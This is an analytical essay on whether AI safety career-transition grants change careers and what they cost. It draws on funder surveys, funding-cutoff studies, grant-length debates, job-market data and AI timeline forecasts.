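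An early count covered three people whom a MIRI recruiter had come across. Two had finished, and both had reproduced several papers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. One got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to move into safety later. The recruiter mainly wanted people who were already mostly sure they wanted to work on AI safety. Choosing such people was a sensible way to avoid wasting stipends, but it makes it more likely that the one who got a safety job would have found one anyway.

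### The 2020 and 2023 surveys

Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team has twice surveyed larger groups about what influenced their careers. In 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel looked for people who were doing or considering longtermist work, whose careers seemed especially valuable, and who had mostly come to the team's notice since mid-2017. They asked well-connected advisers to suggest names in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity. As a rough test, advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, which Rose acknowledged could bias the results.

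The team invited 242 people, offered each of them $200 and got 217 replies. A response rate of about 90 percent is impressive for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, so bias from people declining to answer is likely to be small. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem.

Respondents described in their own words what had increased the good they expected to do, and answered questions about 34 particular organisations, writings, groups and discussion platforms. The team often weighted the answers by its best guess at the value of each person's career. Rose reported that organisations got 60 to 70 percent of the credit, books and other content 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 percent. On a separate measure that also counted conversations and other direct contact, specific people got about 30 percent of the credit and organisations about 40 percent.

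None of this credit can be assigned to individual grants. The closest Open Philanthropy came in the 2020 survey was an optional question about which of nine kinds of help, such as mentorship, social events and "Scholarships/early financial support", would have been very useful to respondents personally. Respondents could choose as many as they liked, and 64 percent chose at least one. The financial option included merit scholarships, money for independent work and top-ups to existing income. Earlier money would have helped most students, so choosing that option doesn't show that it would have changed a respondent's career.

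The survey was also too early to test the career programme. Rose thought most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy ran the survey between September and November 2020, just after launching the programme, so hardly any respondents could have received a grant from it, let alone finished one.

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and at safety, policy and capacity-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Respondents were asked to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current path. Answers could include personal influences, such as a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table gives some of the answers Bergal reported.

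| Influence named in the top four | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

The table has no row for career grants. The 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may have meant a grant, a job there or something its staff wrote. Even if they all meant grants, the 4 percent figure would be weak evidence of how well the grants work, because we don't know how many respondents had received one. If only 20 of the 329 had received a career grant and ten of them put it in their top four, career grants would appear in the table at 3 percent even though they had mattered a great deal to half the people who got one.

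Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves, and that people may have thought of projects the funder supports because the funder was asking. She doesn't report a response rate. Most of the influences date from 2020 to 2022, and the field has changed so much since then that the results are already old.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey to support a firmer conclusion, that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate efforts to build the field. But 80,000 Hours has an interest in that reading, because it takes money from Coefficient Giving and was the second most common answer. Respondents can also truthfully list something among their top four influences even if they would have made the same choice without it.

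Memory can make this worse, because someone who has worked in AI safety for years may remember being more committed at the start than they were, and so underestimate how much a grant helped. Open Philanthropy raised a similar concern about the 2020 answers, that people may remember their past views as closer to their current ones than they were. Respondents could also overestimate how much a grant helped, because they may feel grateful to a funder that supports them or their employer.

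Both surveys also consist mostly of success stories. They include very few people who tried the work and left, or who considered it and never started. A programme that put off as many people as it attracted could still do very well in such a survey, because the people it put off would mostly be missing from it.

### The argument for capacity building

Bergal uses the surveys and her interviews to support what she calls the multiplier effect. Suppose someone can spend a little time either doing safety work or persuading an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their life. Persuading the friend is probably the better choice, because it adds almost a whole second career. Bergal accepts that this depends on how good the person's own work would have been and whether such persuasion is practical. She thinks there is good evidence that it is practical, because so many people credit their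 careers to efforts that are fairly easy to repeat.

She therefore thinks many of the people now joining organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting capacity-building organisations or joining them early. Her team had 11 staff when she wrote and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2021, when she divided her time between capacity building and technical safety grants, she judged the capacity-building team to be several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical opportunities have improved a lot since then.

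An intervention's multiplier depends on how much it changes a person's career. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He credits a call with 80,000 Hours, among other things, for pushing him to look into safety work. If that call made the difference, it added a whole career to AI safety. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that being around people in Oxford who were thinking about AI safety may have made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Those six months are valuable, but they amount to a much smaller multiplier than a whole career.

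The argument is also weaker for career grants than for the rest of the team's spending. Bergal names four kinds of project that tend to work: content, groups, upskilling programmes and events. She suspects that programmes and events help largely by letting newcomers talk to more experienced people. A grant for solitary study doesn't do this, although some career grants also pay for contact. Cai's covered a week at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many safety researchers work.

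One critic of her post guessed that half the people who start serious AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and that recruiting complete beginners may therefore already be a poor use of money. Supporters replied that most of the good comes from policy, communication and helping people understand the situation, and that even some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. This is a reasonable defense of a grant to someone like Hazell, but it is less reassuring about a grant to the physicist, a beginner who wants to do technical research.

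The value of a grant also depends on what the recipient gives up. Someone with ten years' experience in public health already does good, so a grant that moves them into AI safety should be credited only with how much more good they do there. One supporter pointed to two doctors from public health who now do excellent work on AI risk, which shows that such moves can succeed but not that the average one does.

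Other critics fear that recruits will end up making AI more powerful. MATS alumni in safety jobs reportedly outnumber those in jobs that advance AI capabilities by eight to one, but nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for career grants. Bergal accepts that capacity building can misrepresent ideas, alienate potential allies or empower people who do damage, and she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. She thinks the benefits have probably been much larger than the harms.

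### What happens on either side of a cutoff

Researchers who study science funding have a better method than asking recipients. Reviewers often score applications and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be about equally good, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It also deals with the problem of people missing from the data, provided researchers follow up rejected applicants as carefully as successful ones.

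Jacob and Lefgren used this approach in *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), which studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. A postdoctoral fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20 percent. In a companion study of standard NIH research grants, which are worth far more, they found an increase of only about 7 percent. They suggested that scientists who miss out on a large NIH grant often find money elsewhere.

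Those fellows resemble career-grant recipients more than the senior Howard Hughes investigators do, because they were near the start of their careers and got the money partly for training. The result makes it plausible that a modest grant at this stage has a real effect, but it can't show whether a grant brings someone into a new field, because the applicants already had doctorates and worked in research. The contrast with the larger grants is at least as useful. Coefficient Giving is right to ask whether applicants could get the money elsewhere, because a grant that replaces another funder's money achieves very little.

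*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines recent PhDs who applied to a Dutch research programme. Applicants just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research funding over the following eight years as those just below it. The researchers found no evidence that the first grant led to this gap by helping winners achieve more. Winning seemed to be an advantage in itself, and part of the gap arose because losing applicants applied less often for further grants.

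A study that copied this design could overstate the benefit of a grant, because rejection may itself discourage people from entering the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of people just above Coefficient Giving's bar enter AI safety, compared with 40 percent of those just below it. If 45 percent of both groups would have entered without the programme, the grant raised the chance by 15 percentage points and the rejection lowered it by five. Crediting the whole 20-point gap to the money would count the discouragement of rejected applicants as a benefit.

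A cutoff study also measures a grant's effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may be more likely to enter the field without help, so the effect on them could be smaller. But borderline applicants are the ones who matter when a funder is deciding whether to raise or lower the bar.

Coefficient Giving could presumably contact its rejected applicants later, but the sample would probably be too small. Even a simple comparison of two otherwise identical groups would need about 170 people in each to reliably detect a rise from 45 to 60 percent. The programme may have funded only about 120 people between 2022 and mid-2025, and most of them would not have been close to the funding cutoff. With 30 people on each side of the cutoff, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 25 percentage points. Pooling data with BlueDot would help, and so would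 choosing at random among borderline applicants for a few years.

### What a changed career costs

Until someone does such a study, a funder has to guess how much its grants change. The arithmetic shows how much depends on the guess. Suppose a grant costs $45,000 and raises the chance that someone enters AI safety from 45 to 60 percent. Out of 100 recipients, 60 enter, of whom 45 would have done so anyway. The funder has spent $4.5 million on 15 additional people, or $300,000 each. More generally, the cost per additional entrant is

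G / (p₁ − p₀),

where G is the cost of the grant, p₁ is the chance of entry with it and p₀ is the chance without it. A funder that simply divided its spending by the 60 people who entered would get $75,000, which is too low by a factor of four.

The cost per additional entrant is very sensitive to p₀, the share of recipients who would have entered the field without the grant, which nobody observes. The cost is $150,000 if p₀ is 30 percent and $900,000 if it is 55 percent. Outsiders would see the same 60 successful recipients in both cases.

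If the recipient is certain to enter anyway and the grant only brings this forward by four months, a third of a year of extra work costs $45,000, so a full year costs $135,000. An additional entrant costs $300,000 but may work for many years. If they stay for five, each year costs $60,000, which is cheaper than bringing someone's entry forward. The cost per year is the same if the additional entrant stays for about two years and three months.

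Most grants probably do some of both. If an additional entrant works for T years and the grant brings everyone else's entry forward by a years, the expected amount of extra work per grant is

(p₁ − p₀)T + p₀a.

The table divides $45,000 by this amount. It keeps the chance of entry with the grant at 60 percent and the time saved at four months, and it assumes that people who start earlier don't leave earlier.

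| Chance of entry without the grant | Years an additional entrant stays | Cost per extra year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | $28,000 |
| 45% | 10 | $27,000 |
| 45% | 5 | $50,000 |
| 45% | 2 | $100,000 |
| 55% | 5 | $104,000 |
| 60% | any | $225,000 |

In the last row, the grant only affects how soon recipients enter the field. The cost is higher than $135,000 because the funder also pays for the 40 percent of recipients who never enter. If Cai's and Hazell's accounts are typical, career grants belong near the bottom of the table. They may belong higher if such accounts come mostly from determined people who succeed with or without help.

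The comparison also depends on expectations about AI. Someone who thinks human safety research will matter for only two more years should not count on ten years of useful work from anyone. Speed is then relatively more valuable, because four months is a sixth of the time left.

The costs in the table would be lower if they accounted for money that recipients return when they find a job early. The table also assumes that each new person adds to the total amount of work, which is doubtful while jobs are scarce. If the physicist gets the last opening on an interpretability team, the field gains only the difference between the physicist's work and that of the candidate who would otherwise have been hired. If half of the 15 additional entrants displaced someone just as good, the cost of adding one person to the field would double to $600,000.

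## How long the money lasts and what happens when it ends

The physicist's grant pays her rent for six months. If she hasn't found a job by then, she has to pay the rent herself, and she may leave AI safety because another field hires her first.

### The exchange between Mathieu Putz and Oliver Habryka

The clearest public account of how long career grants last comes from an argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Someone had urged grantmakers to fund young researchers without asking questions. Mathieu Putz of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team pointed out that the career programme existed. Long-Term Future Fund manager Oliver Habryka, who also works on LessWrong, replied that people should mostly not rely on Open Philanthropy's money to make large career changes.

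Habryka didn't object to taking the money itself, but he advised against quitting a job for a promise of one year's funding, because changing careers usually takes longer than that. He suggested negotiating for two or three years, or finding a second funder to cover another year or two. He would largely discount any assurance from staff about future grants, or about an "exit grant" to soften the end of funding. He thought the same of many funders, but believed people were especially likely to misjudge Open Philanthropy.

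Putz said that career grants are one-off by default. Most last less than a year, and the main exception he could think of was PhDs. He believed most recipients understood that the grants are one-off, since most don't reapply and the programme's name includes the word "transition". When a grant is for independent research, staff sometimes tell the recipient that they are unlikely to renew it. He considered short grants reasonable, especially because recipients know the length when they accept.

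He also guessed that most recipients find paid positions in less than a year. He gave no figures, and it isn't clear whether he was counting from the start or the end of the grant, or whether the positions were all in AI safety.

Habryka agreed that much of this funding could be short-term. He still worried that few organisations had the money to employ people for work he thought good. Someone who had given up career capital for a grant might then take a job at a company building more powerful AI because they needed the income. He thought there was a decent chance that this shortage of funded jobs would ease within a year or two.

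The two disagree less than Habryka's opening advice suggests. A consultant who takes three months to explore AI policy, and can go back to consulting, risks little by accepting a short grant. Habryka's warning applies to someone who resigns from a good job to start research that will need a second year. Putz's description of the rules gives that person no reason to expect a renewal. A second funder would help, but its money would probably have to cover a later period, because recipients can't by default hold two awards for the same expenses.

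In *ryancarey's shortform*, ryancarey reports that grants of about 12 months seem to be the norm even for highly capable individuals, and argues for two to five years. He says longer grants would mean fewer applications to write and evaluate, and would let people plan further ahead. He considers career security the biggest benefit. That argument applies both to researchers who would otherwise reapply every year and to career grant recipients, but longer career grants would hardly reduce paperwork if most recipients never reapply.

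### Habryka's claims about the donor

Habryka also predicted that later support would depend on the political priorities and reputational concerns of the donors, Good Ventures and Dustin Moskovitz. He called this speculation, although he was confident of the broad trends. In his view, they avoid most work that might look weird or alienate potential allies, such as the Democratic Party, AI companies and government departments. His examples of such work included research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

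Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would leave several smaller causes, which it said made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. The exchange between Putz and Habryka came after this announcement. Tremlett (2024) noted in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the causes or organisations affected. An applicant at the time would therefore have struggled to check whether the job they were training for was in a field Good Ventures had left.

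Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, rejected much of such criticism in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that most guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy declined a grant were wrong, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points. He described Good Ventures as among the most flexible of the AI donors Open Philanthropy advised. When a reader pressed him, he confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy but far narrower than Habryka had claimed, and that his team recommended such work to other donors.

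Habryka was right that the donor had limits outsiders couldn't easily see, but his account of its motives remains unproven. He had reason to be critical, since he had said his own organisation, Lightcone, could no longer get this money. A commenter on the LessWrong thread complained that he gave few specifics beyond Lightcone and right-wing figures, and someone at Redwood Research disputed his guess that Redwood couldn't get funding.

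The donor's preferences probably affect career-grant recipients mostly through their employers. The physicist won't normally ask for a second grant, but if she joins an organisation that relies on Good Ventures' money, her salary depends on the donor continuing to like that organisation's work.

### A six-month grant and a four-month job search

The physicist's $27,000 budget includes $2,950 a month for living costs and health insurance. Suppose she has $8,000 in savings, spends the grant as planned and then looks for work for four months. She gives up the desk and the cloud computing. She starts a job in month 11 and gets her first paycheck at the end of that month. The $4,800 she set aside for tax is still in her account, but she will owe it later.

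| End of month | Her own savings | Cash in her account, including tax money |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (grant ends) | $8,000 | $12,800 |
| 7 | $5,050 | $9,850 |
| 8 | $2,100 | $6,900 |
| 9 | −$850 | $3,950 |
| 10 | −$3,800 | $1,000 |
| 11, just before her first salary | −$6,750 | −$1,950 |

She uses up her own money in month nine and starts spending the tax money. By her first payday, she has spent all of that too and borrowed $1,950. To get through the search without borrowing, she would have needed $9,950 in savings at the start, or $14,750 to avoid spending the tax money too. If Putz meant that people find work within a year of the grant's end, an unlucky recipient might need about $35,400 for living costs.

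She plans to spend month six writing up her work and applying for jobs. Starting applications in month four would help, although she would have less to show employers. Waiting six weeks for another funder's decision would cost her about $4,100 in living expenses, and a late decision can upset a budget that allowed for the promised wait. JJ Hepburn, describing his own experience of AI safety funding, argued that certainty matters more than speed. He would rather expect a slow decision than expect one in 30 days and get it in 35.

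The funder could pay for the job search in advance. Four more months of living costs would raise her grant to $38,800, so the money that now pays for 100 such grants would pay for about 70. Paying only those who are still looking for work would be cheaper. If recipients needed two extra months on average, the guarantee would cost an average of $5,900 per recipient, and the same money would pay for about 82 grants. One commenter on Asya Bergal's post about capacity building proposed a more generous guarantee for people who try to start field-building projects and fail. It would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected most of them to find one within months, so the funder would rarely pay for long.

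A guarantee weakens the incentive to take the first reasonable job, but that job may be outside AI safety, in which case the funder should be glad if the physicist can afford to wait for another interview.

### Savings, dependants and visas

The same grant is much riskier for some people than for others. The physicist could search for a year if she had $40,000 in savings. Without savings, she would start spending the money she set aside for taxes in month seven and run out during month eight. Being able to move back in with parents also lowers the risk, but that won't appear in an application.

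Children make the gap more expensive. If the physicist paid $1,500 a month for childcare, she would need $22,250 instead of $14,750 to reach her first payday without spending the money set aside for tax. A partner's salary could cover this, but a single parent might sensibly refuse a grant that a childless 23-year-old would readily accept. Mid-career people are also more likely to have mortgages and to be giving up good salaries, so opening the programme to them in 2023 helped less than it could have.

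Visa rules can prevent someone from taking a grant. Many work visas are tied to a particular employer, and a grant for independent study doesn't replace that employer. In the US, someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. They might be able to study in their home country at lower cost, but would then have to look for work from abroad.

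These people may never apply, so even a careful comparison of successful and rejected applicants would leave them out. A funder could ask those who decline or abandon a grant whether money was the reason. It could also offer longer grants to applicants without savings, but it would have to ask about their finances, which some would find intrusive.

### Who is hiring in 2026

Demand for experienced people is high. LinkedIn announced on October 1 that demand for AI safety hires had risen 91 percent in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* in the Korean newspaper 세계일보. LinkedIn's category is much broader than catastrophic risk, because it includes policy work and building safeguards into ordinary products. The same article lists pay of $350,000 to $500,000 for an alignment research post at Anthropic, and $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a risk mitigation researcher at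 OpenAI.

METR has 35 staff and would like to be many times larger. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, reports her saying that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find the people, even with pay of up to $503,000. At least for METR, this is the reverse of the shortage Habryka described, which he had allowed might ease.

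*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on June 17, excluding the leading AI companies. Only 6 percent, about four roles, were open to beginners, meaning that they had a title like "intern" or "junior" or asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46 percent had an explicitly senior title. Roughly half fell into neither group, and a physicist with a doctorate might qualify for some of those. The count covers one day and only organisations with machine-readable job listings, and it excludes jobs that employers fill through contacts.

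The UK's AI Security Institute, where former grant recipient Alexandra Souly works, had eight job listings in October 2026. Four were expressions of interest, which let people register without applying for a specific vacancy, and one of those was for a research director. At least three of the other four were for senior or lead posts.

*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, an older analysis by 80,000 Hours of its job board, also found few entry-level positions and advised beginners to build career capital first. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy's generalist grantmaking jobs often suited people straight out of university, but that it could hire only so many of them before it needed more experienced managers. A field short of senior people will therefore also be short of junior jobs, and a grant that trains another beginner won't ease that shortage for several years.

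Nobody appears to publish the number of applicants per AI safety post. CWU Career Services' *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) reports that US students graduating in 2026 had submitted 23 applications for each full-time job, about double the figure for the class of 2023. That covers graduates in general, and a well-known safety organisation could easily attract many more applications per post. Planning for a four-month job search therefore seems sensible rather than pessimistic for the physicist.

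A mentored fellowship could fill the gap if the dates work out. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and warns that they run once or twice a year with short application windows. Many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed by October. The physicist should apply near the start of her grant, because if she waits until month six, she could narrowly miss a deadline and lose half a year.

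Other funders may also appear. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen discusses Habryka's plan for a better platform for the S-process, in which several advisers help donors divide their money among projects. Chen has also launched Surplus, an incubator for software projects in AI safety and effective altruism. Neither is an obvious way to cover living costs between a study grant and a first job.

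### A PhD that ends in 2031

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 avoids most of these money problems until autumn 2031. The risk is that AI will be doing the work she trained for by then. One critic of Bergal's post expects AI to outdo top human experts at almost all intellectual work in 2028, three years before she graduates.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. Even at the slower pace, that length would grow roughly 10,000-fold in five years. If an AI could do a one-hour task in 2026, by 2031 it could do one that takes a person five years of full-time work, about as long as the PhD. Trends rarely hold that long, but the student would be counting on this one slowing a great deal.

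The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower change. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel was forecasting when AI would beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is much harder than completing longer tasks, so part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

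The table compares the PhD with six months of study and a four-month job search, both starting in October 2026. It assumes that human safety research stops being useful at the end of the year shown.

| Last useful year | Years of work by the short route | Years of work after the PhD | How much more valuable each year after the PhD must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.4 | 0 | The PhD can't catch up |
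| 2035 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 times |
| 2050 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 1.2 times |

If useful work ends on the panel's median date, the doctorate needs to make the student only about 20 percent more productive, which seems easy for someone who wants to lead research. If it ends in 2035, the doctorate has to double the value of each year of work. The table understates the PhD's value because it leaves out research done before graduation. Counting the last two years of the doctorate in full would reduce the 2035 multiplier to about 1.35. The table also favors the short route, since a new graduate with six months of study might not find a research job in four months, or at all.

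People may also keep doing useful work for years after AI can do their jobs. Governments might still want human experts to check AI systems' safety research, and a doctorate could help someone become one. But a student who mainly expects to contribute experiments has more reason to worry about 2028 than one who wants to advise a regulator.

She can start before deciding whether the forecast is right. She could choose a supervisor who will let her work on safety from the first year, and leave if AI improves as fast as the AI Futures trend implies. By default she would return only the unused share of the grant, and she would keep the research she had already done.
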